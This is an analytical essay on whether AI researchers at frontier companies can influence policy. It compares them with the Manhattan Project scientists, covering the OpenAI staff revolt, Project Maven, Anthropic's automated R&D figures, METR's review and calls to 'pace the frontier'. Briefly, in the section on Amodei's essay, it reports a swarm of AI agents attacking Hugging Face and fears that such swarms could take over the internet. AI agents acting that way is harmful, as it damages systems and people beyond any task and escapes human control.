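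The companies pay this much because delay is expensive. Anthropic took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026 and $183 million a day in the third. If that growth had come a day later, Anthropic would have spent one more day at the lower rate and taken in about $56 million less. Not all of the growth came from better models, and few researchers could delay a model by a day by leaving. But a package of several million dollars can be a bargain for a researcher who might. Her departure would also help any competitor she joined.

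Scarcity gives a researcher leverage over an employer because she can threaten to leave, and hiring somebody else would not quickly make up for the loss. Employers usually respond by offering her more money, since that costs them less than letting her decide which customers to refuse. Los Alamos similarly kept its recruits by letting them stay civilians. Bacher's letter of acceptance was to count as his resignation if the scientists lost that status.

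High pay can also make researchers less independent, because someone who would forfeit shares by leaving has a reason to stay quiet until they vest.

Even someone with very scarce skills may be unable to change a policy alone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and the project continued without him. He is the only scientist known to have quit it for reasons of conscience, and security officials stopped him from telling his colleagues why he left.

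A researcher who resigns today can at least publicly explain why. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that his departure added to public anxiety about AI, and within days Amodei and Altman were calling for slower development. Coxon may have influenced the timing, though both men already had reason to speak because of OpenAI's security incidents. Any influence he had came from publicity, because Anthropic could easily absorb the loss of one researcher.

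Junior researchers are in a weaker position. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that junior hiring at Anthropic fell from 27 per cent to 9 per cent, apparently as a share of technical hires. Senior researchers can be scarce even when there are few junior openings. If other companies do the same, fewer people will get the experience that makes a researcher hard to replace. Researchers who already have that experience would then keep their leverage, unless AI acquires the same skills first.

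### Staff power or executive power at OpenAI?

When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, the directors could not have hired replacements in time. Staff also risked little by making the threat, because Microsoft had offered everyone a job. The company would have kept its model weights and its name, but lost nearly everyone who knew how to use or improve the models. Being so hard to replace gave the staff strong leverage, and Brookings' venture capitalist lists the episode as evidence that AI staff have unusual power.

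But the staff were asking for the return of their chief executive. Several features of the revolt suggest that they were strengthening one faction of the leadership against another:

- Altman and Brockman had already agreed to join Microsoft, so the staff had leaders to follow.
- Senior managers signed the threat, including Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. So did Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman.
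- Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

Three of the four directors who had removed Altman left the board. Altman could not have won without his employees, because Microsoft wanted them as well as him. But they might not have united without him, and the episode doesn't show that they could have removed him or changed a policy he supported.

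A dispute the following spring is a better test of whether researchers could get what executives did not want to give. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, saying that it had struggled to get computing resources and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike's skills were scarce enough that he joined Anthropic within weeks, but that scarcity had not got his team the computing power it wanted.

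The two disputes differed in both aim and size. More than 700 people threatened to leave in 2023, while a few left in 2024. Mass resignation over safety might have worked, but it would have been harder to organise than the 2023 threat because staff disagreed much more about safety than about Altman, and no company had offered to hire everyone who objected.

The best-placed researchers can also become executives by starting their own companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start theirs, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Brookings compares them with the eight engineers who left the semiconductor company Shockley in 1957 to found Fairchild. A physicist who disliked American weapons policy could not start a company to build nuclear weapons. Founding a company gives a few researchers lasting influence over what it does, but only if investors will pay for the computers.

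### Project Maven and Google's return to military work

In 2018, Google employees asked for something that managers did not already want, an end to the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from military drones. After news of Google's involvement broke in March, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October, it also withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

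The signatories were under 4 per cent of the workforce, but some were hard to replace, and managers worried about recruitment. Giving in also cost Google little immediate revenue. According to internal accounts, the contract was initially worth $9 million to $15 million, about 0.01 per cent of the year's revenue, although Google had hoped for much larger contracts to follow.

The Pentagon did not stop. Palantir took over much of the work, and in 2024 the Army gave it a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven software. Google's own policy changed more slowly:

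| Date | Google's decision |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | It rules out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violates international norms |
| December 2022 | It wins a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle |
| April 2024 | It dismisses about 50 employees after protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government |
| February 2025 | It removes the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles |
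| July 2025 | It wins a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million |
| 2026 | It supplies Gemini for the Pentagon's classified networks |

Hassabis, who had once advised researchers to vote with their feet, co-wrote the announcement of the February 2025 change. He and a colleague argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. The company still said it would weigh benefits against risks and follow international law, but managers would now make that judgement, and employees no longer had a rule to point to.

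The written commitment the employees had won lasted less than seven years. Google's staff roughly doubled in that time, and many of them had never taken part in the Maven dispute. The company also announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, which made managers less worried about resignations and staff more worried about being fired. Competition with China and the war in Ukraine may also have changed some employees' minds about military work. Reis points to continued resistance, including an anonymous letter from Google and Amazon workers against the Israeli contract, but the companies kept that contract.

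Employees had more success on their own working conditions. In November 2018 about 20,000 walked out for a day over sexual harassment, and Belfield writes that the walkout helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff. Meeting such a demand loses the company little business, and no competitor can undo the concession. Employees' refusal of Maven still delayed Google's involvement in military AI by several years, a real achievement for a few thousand people. The delay would have lasted longer if they had obtained something managers could not later remove, such as a vote on the board.

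### How much of Anthropic's research AI does

Governments trained more physicists after the war. American universities awarded fewer than 200 physics doctorates a year before the war and about 500 a year by the early 1950s. Electronic computers also took over much of the calculation for the hydrogen bomb, but no machine of that period could propose a design or write the program that tested it. AI researchers, unlike the physicists, are building something that might replace them at their own work.

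Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much code AI writes. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines entering production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given figures of 90 per cent or more, but those include experimental code and short scripts. Fortune (2026) reported that a company spokesperson put the share at 70 to 90 per cent in January, and also reported a figure of about 30 per cent for Microsoft from April 2025.

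Writing 80 per cent of the code is not the same as doing 80 per cent of the research, because somebody still has to decide what the code is for and whether it works. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

A second measure covers research more directly. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. The index rates tasks from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per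 cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic compiled the index itself from Slack messages and other internal records, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports, and used AI to rate work done by AI. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges this problem and the lack of any standard method. It was also about to sell shares, which gave it a commercial reason to make its product look capable, although a high figure also invites regulation.

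Anthropic's experiments suggest which parts of a researcher's job are most exposed:

- **Optimising code:** Asked to speed up a program that trains a small model, Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold gain. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
- **Running a project:** Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the two models' performance, while two researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.
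- **Choosing the next step:** At 129 moments when researchers had taken a wrong turn, another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's 64 per cent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

The last result is the most relevant to leverage. AI already beats researchers at carrying out well-defined experiments, but good researchers are still usually better at choosing which experiments to run. Anthropic expects AI's judgement to improve as its other skills have, but it has much less evidence for this than it has on coding.

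### METR's outside check

Between mid-August and late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

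This supports Anthropic's claim that AI is speeding up its research, but not the idea that researchers have become unnecessary. Staff told METR that progress came mainly from using AI as an assistant, and a simple calculation suggests the same. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. For research to go twice as fast, most of the gain would have to come from AI helping with work that people still direct closely. The calculation is crude, because Anthropic's index doesn't measure hours and faster work doesn't necessarily mean better models.

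In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the small sample, the wording of the questions and earlier research on how badly people calibrate such answers.

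Self-reporting did not always exaggerate, however. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check how far either judgement is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement that ETV Bharat quotes, McCandlish, the co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

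The secrecy also affects bargaining. Managers can see how much of each team's work AI could take over, while a researcher deciding whether to threaten to leave may know this only about her own team.

### Would a walkout still hurt?

Automation can increase researchers' leverage before reducing it. Suppose a company has 100 researchers who each produce one unit of work a month, and 60 walk out.

| What AI can do | Output before | Output after | Loss |
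|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Double each researcher's output | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Double output, and let those who stay cover half the missing work | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Do all the work unaided | 200 | 200 | 0 |

While AI only assists researchers, it makes each of them more productive, so a company loses more output when one leaves, which gives her more leverage. Her leverage falls once the remaining researchers can direct the AI she used to direct, and it disappears if the AI no longer needs anyone to direct it. In the meantime, competitors' use of AI may also make a walkout more damaging, because a month's delay puts a company further behind when everyone is moving faster.

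Anthropic in late 2026 seems to be between the second and third rows. Business Today reports that its AI agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, so the 40 researchers who stayed would struggle to direct their colleagues' agents as well as their own. But managers now make twice as many changes to the code as they used to. In an ordinary strike, managers try to keep the plant running with a skeleton staff. Anthropic's skeleton staff would be more capable than most, which weakens Belfield's case for researchers' bargaining power.

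Leverage will probably also shift to fewer people. A company that needs human judgement more than human coding will depend on the people who choose the experiments, many of whom are senior, own a lot of shares and have close ties to the executives. Engineers whose main skill is carrying out other people's ideas are most at risk of losing leverage. A protest as large as the one over Project Maven would then do less damage than a refusal by 20 research leaders, who would find it easier to agree but might be less inclined to object.

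How long this lasts is very uncertain. METR saw no important obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that its staff also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that can fully build its own successor less than a year away. But Anthropic points out that when one stage of a process speeds up, the slower stages limit the whole, and its engineers already struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. If such bottlenecks persist, researchers could remain hard to replace for years after AI does most of their present tasks.

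### What automation does for the companies

The companies own the AI that replaces researchers' labour, including its weights, and own or rent the computers it runs on. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and none could take its skills to a competitor. As AI does more of the research, staff have less leverage over the company, and fewer people can obstruct executives' decisions. Fewer people may also know about those decisions, which matters because the campaign against Maven began when employees found out what their company was doing.

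Automation does not strengthen the company against the state in the same way, because its competitors are automating their research too. The company would gain leverage only if automation gave it another lead like the one Anthropic briefly had with Mythos. Automated research also needs more computing power, which makes the company more dependent on its chip and cloud suppliers and on the governments that regulate them.

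Companies may even lose some protection against government orders. At present, staff could obstruct an order under the Defense Production Act to retrain a model by resigning. If the model could do most of the retraining itself, a government would need only the company's systems and a few willing people to direct them. Theft would also become more damaging, because a government that stole a model able to do AI research could use it to do much of the work of the company's researchers.

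## Public trust in scientists and in companies

Automation weakens people whose influence depends on work they can withhold, but experts can also have influence because others believe them. This influence can grow after they have delivered their work. Few Americans had heard of the atomic scientists before August 1945, but the bombing of Hiroshima gave them an audience.

Voters and legislators cannot check a claim about plutonium, or about AI that designs its own successor, so they consider whether the person making it is in a position to know and would gain by misleading them. The physicists had less to gain from their warnings than AI companies do, because they did not sell the technology they warned about.

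### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

In the summer of 1945, two War Department lawyers drafted a bill on atomic energy from a proposal by Bush and Conant. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October. The bill would have created a part-time commission with sweeping powers, and a full-time administrator and deputy who could both be military officers. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules could have received ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

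May's committee held a single day of hearings, on 9 October, at which Groves, Bush and Conant spoke for the bill. Szilard, the physicist Edward Condon and the chemist Harold Urey called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The scientists mainly argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage science, and that atomic weapons needed international control, according to Garisto's *December 1945* (2021). Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge added that the commission would answer to nobody and could use its own security rules to hide its mistakes.

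The best-known physicists mostly stayed out of the campaign against the bill. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings, according to Atomic Archive. The staff at Los Alamos were slow to take a position because many of them were loyal to Oppenheimer. The campaign therefore depended on less famous scientists at several laboratories, who kept in touch by telephone and telegram.

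They put pressure on Congress in several ways:

- **Hearings:** May gave way and added a second day, 18 October, when Szilard and Herbert Anderson, another Chicago physicist, testified against the bill.
- **Lobbying:** By the end of October, the four main project sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week.
- **Organisation:** Local associations formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists, which had a small Washington office and one secretary.
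- **Allies:** The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, supported civilian control.
- **Public education:** Scientists gave talks and interviews, and in March 1946 the Federation published *One World or None*, a short book with essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others. It sold about 100,000 copies.

TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that a few scientists also talked of violating the Army's security rules to force a showdown. The campaign succeeded without this step. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a replacement that most of the scientists liked. His committee had spent much of the previous two months learning physics, with Condon as its adviser.

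The scientists then had to defend the new bill. After the Canadian spy scandal broke, Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with the right to look into nearly everything the civilian commission did. A public outcry led senators to narrow the board's role to military uses of atomic energy. The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote against it on 1 June 1946. The House passed its version by 265 votes to 79 in July, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

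### What the scientists won

| Aim | What the Act contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian control | Five full-time civilian commissioners, with a military liaison committee; the president could order them to deliver weapons to the armed forces | Largely achieved |
| Freedom to share research | Restricted Data, with penalties up to death for disclosing it in order to harm the United States | Lost |
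| International control | A clause under which a later treaty would override the Act | No treaty followed |

The Act set harsher maximum penalties for secrecy violations than the bill the scientists had defeated. The National WWII Museum says that restrictions on sharing knowledge were relaxed, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's text.

Historians give the scientists a good deal of credit for civilian control. *Liminal 1946* (2013) calls them "a formidable lobby" that found allies in the Senate. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that Congress rejected the Army's bill because it gave the military too much power, an argument the scientists had pushed particularly hard. Donald Strickland, whose history Garisto quotes, thought their campaign was perhaps the only sustained, organised political activity by scientists as such in world history.

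The scientists also had a lot of help. Truman's own staff disliked the way the War Department had rushed the May-Johnson bill to Congress. McMahon was a first-term senator looking for an issue, and Vandenberg had already held up the bill in the Senate. Americans had long distrusted a powerful peacetime army. McMahon also presented the dispute as a choice between soldiers and civilians, although the May-Johnson bill provided for a form of civilian control too. The scientists made the bill politically risky to support, but politicians with their own reasons for opposing it defeated it. This first success was also easier than getting a bill passed, because a bill has to get through every stage in Congress to become law.

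### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan

International control required the agreement of the Soviet Union, which American public opinion could not influence. In January 1946, Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy at the State Department, to work out a policy. Lilienthal chaired its panel of consultants, and Oppenheimer taught the other members the physics and shaped much of their plan. The committee's report, released in March, reasoned as follows:

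1. A country with its own uranium mines, enrichment plants and large reactors could secretly divert material to bombs, and inspectors could never be sure of catching it.
2. An international authority should therefore own the mines and run the dangerous plants, and license countries to run only the safe ones.
3. If a country then built or seized a dangerous plant, that alone would be a violation, and other countries would have time to react before it had a bomb.

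This was probably the greatest influence any project physicist had on a proposal for international control, but it did not last. Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who made two important changes to the plan before presenting it to the United Nations on 14 June. He added punishment for violators and barred countries from using their veto to escape it. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones. In December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with Poland and the Soviet Union abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

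Many scientists blamed Baruch's terms for the failure. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he was unlikely to let foreigners own Soviet mines under any plan. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) blames part of the failure on the scientists themselves, who could not raise enough money to extend their publicity from radio to print and did not tell listeners what to do. The article argues that a better campaign might have persuaded Truman to negotiate further. Perhaps it would have, but Stalin also had to agree.

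### Were the physicists disinterested?

Many Americans saw the scientists as political outsiders. A contemporary article quoted by the museum called them "men almost from a different planet, politically speaking". TIME wrote that they behaved as if they were the world's guilty men. Their remorse probably helped people trust them, because scientists who regretted what they had built did not seem to be promoting it.

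The Manhattan Project scientists did have interests of their own. Many physicists thought the May-Johnson bill threatened their whole discipline, and they were the people most likely to go to prison under it. They wanted to publish, travel and choose their own research, and many later worked in laboratories funded by the Atomic Energy Commission. But they owned no part of the bomb and made no money from its use. Their argument that there was no lasting secret also reduced the value of what only they knew. They therefore had little to gain financially but did have a stake in their working conditions, which may explain why they organised more effectively against the May-Johnson bill than they had against the bombing of Japan.

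### Public opinion about AI companies

Americans trust scientists much more than they trust businesses that use AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of October 2024, 76 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 31 per cent trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. The questions differ, so the results are only roughly comparable. Both surveys came before the security incidents of 2026.

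Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports more recent figures on AI itself. Four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if these slow development. Sixty-seven per cent think AI is advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent too slowly. These answers don't show that Americans trust the companies that ask for rules. Someone who thinks Amodei is after money can still agree with him that his industry needs a regulator, and may take his warning as an admission.

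Researchers at AI companies are employees, and many own shares, although they might expect the public to treat them as scientists. Outsiders can't easily tell where their financial interest lies, because a slowdown could lower the value of the shares, whereas a rule that kept out competitors could raise it. An academic with no shares has motives that are easier to judge but often knows less about the newest models. The Manhattan Project physicists had inside knowledge and no financial stake, a combination that hardly anyone at a leading AI company has.

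### Lobbying and election spending

AI companies also try to influence policy with money, which the atomic scientists could barely do. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Much larger sums go into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI rules.

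Supporters of regulation have wealthy donors too. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, raised $1.2 million on the first day of his congressional campaign in October 2025. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* suggests that one reason was the wealth of AI safety advocates, many of whom had joined the industry early. Money can buy either side advertising and access, but it also makes the innocence that helped the scientists in 1945 harder to claim.

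The companies' positions on state laws are more informative than their general statements. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A milder bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, while OpenAI preferred that California accept compliance with federal or European rules. In January 2026, OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media jointly backed a California ballot measure on children's use of chatbots.

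A company can also support a law without being bound by it in any important way. Zvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He thinks this shows that a company can give the state one document and run itself by another.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not call for a slowdown yet.

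The letter had about 16 times as many signatures as Szilard's petition. akrolsmir (2026) saved the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*, when it had 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, evidently because signing still seemed risky, even though some of the industry's most senior people had signed. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

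The executives' support made the letter harder for officials to dismiss, but it also makes the letter weak evidence that researchers have influence of their own, because the signatories were asking for something that many of their leaders already supported. The same was true of the staff who wanted Altman back in 2023.

Policy researchers who had not signed found its claims partly convincing. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, thought there was good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They were less sure how much this would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be. They recommended preparing to slow down without deciding yet whether to.

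### Amodei's essay and the responses

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Three days later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

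He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** Each frontier company gives outside testers continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. **Democratic coordination:** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with governments' help where the law gets in the way.
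3. **Global coordination:** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would be useful.

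Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Approving of the essay required very little of these executives, and only Altman promised a specific change.

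The companies have found that promise hard to keep in full. Zvi says they have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei, in his second essay, of 30 November, asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that builds AI. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for research on later models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. People could use that time to study the model. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety research. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

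### What governments did afterwards

Some action came too early for the appeals to have caused it. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act at about the time of the July letter. According to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill would adopt the approach of the California and New York laws at the federal level and add an emergency power to shut systems down, but it would also permanently override state laws on the subject. Congress had not passed it by the end of November.

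Trump rejected the slowdown in September, saying that whoever wins AI wins. Alberto compares this to Truman's treatment of Oppenheimer. He also quotes China's *Global Times*, which called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers. The White House Accord came 17 days after the essay, and Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in early October. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Force's head may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body. That would give executives a formal role in making the rules, although Amodei has written that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone.

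In September, the United States and China discussed an emergency channel for AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). On 19 November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024.

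By then Trump sounded more open to regulation. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) quotes him as favouring "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. The appeals, the accidents, the talks with Xi and the midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress, may each have contributed to this change. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the voters' revolt. Even so, supporters of a strong AI law would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto, whereas the atomic scientists had a president who changed his mind within two months.

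### Sincere warning or business strategy?

A warning that goes against the speaker's own interest deserves more belief than one that helps him. In a hypothetical example, a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be sincerely worried or only pretending, and she expects a sincere company to ask for regulation 80 per cent of the time. If the rules would cost the company a lot, a pretender might ask for them only 10 per cent of the time, so a request should raise her confidence that the company is sincere from 50 to 89 per cent. If the rules would also hurt competitors and bring good publicity, a pretender might ask 60 per cent of the time, and the same request should raise her confidence only to 57 per cent.

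Critics think Amodei's proposals belong to the second case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, similarly argued in Freedom Bunker that the rules were written for companies with large legal teams, and added that Amodei had no plan for controlling the regulators. Amodei's first essay gives the critics some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage, and if so, he gives up little by asking for it.

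In Amodei's reply to such criticism on social media, he rejected the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely, and said that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power. That is true, but some regulations limit powerful companies and others protect them. His specific proposals would have quite different effects:

| Proposal | Who would probably bear most of the cost |
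|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | Smaller developers, if a test costs about the same for everyone |
| A wait before new models do AI research | The leaders, whose models do the most research |
| Keeping companies liable for harm they cause | Companies with many users and a lot of money to lose |
| Letting states pass stricter laws | National companies, which would have to follow several sets of rules |
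| Action against copying models' outputs | Followers, especially Chinese ones |

The waiting period, liability and state laws are evidence of sincerity, because a company that only wanted protection would have little reason to ask for them. The testing requirement and the action against copying could reflect either motive. Testing would burden small companies less if the government paid for it or exempted models well behind the frontier, so Anthropic's position on those details would be further evidence of its motives.

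The timing is mixed evidence for the commercial explanation. The September essay came before Anthropic's share sale and might have attracted investors by making the company's models sound powerful. The November essay came after the sale, when it could no longer help sell those shares. Amodei had also asked the Senate for AI regulation in 2023, long before Anthropic led the field, but he began asking for a slower pace only once the company was at or near the front. If Anthropic falls behind and he still asks for limits, the commercial explanation will become much weaker.

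Anthropic's conduct over the next few months should also help the public judge its sincerity. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the six-week delay to the company's next flagship model "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Extending the delay while Google and OpenAI take its customers would be stronger evidence of sincerity than resuming on schedule, because Anthropic would lose more money. Lobbying records would be even more useful if they showed what each company asked legislators to change, since it would be hard to believe a company again if it had praised a bill in public and asked for exemptions in private.

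The two motives can also coexist. The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed bars on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they sold more illegal alcohol. Inside one AI company, a researcher may sign a letter because she is frightened while an executive also sees an advantage over competitors. But a policy can be judged without knowing anyone's motives. Fist and colleagues tested each policy by its likely effects, including whether it would disadvantage more cautious companies or create a regulator that could concentrate power in a few firms. Twenty-three measures passed, including more public information about automated research and better ways to verify international agreements.
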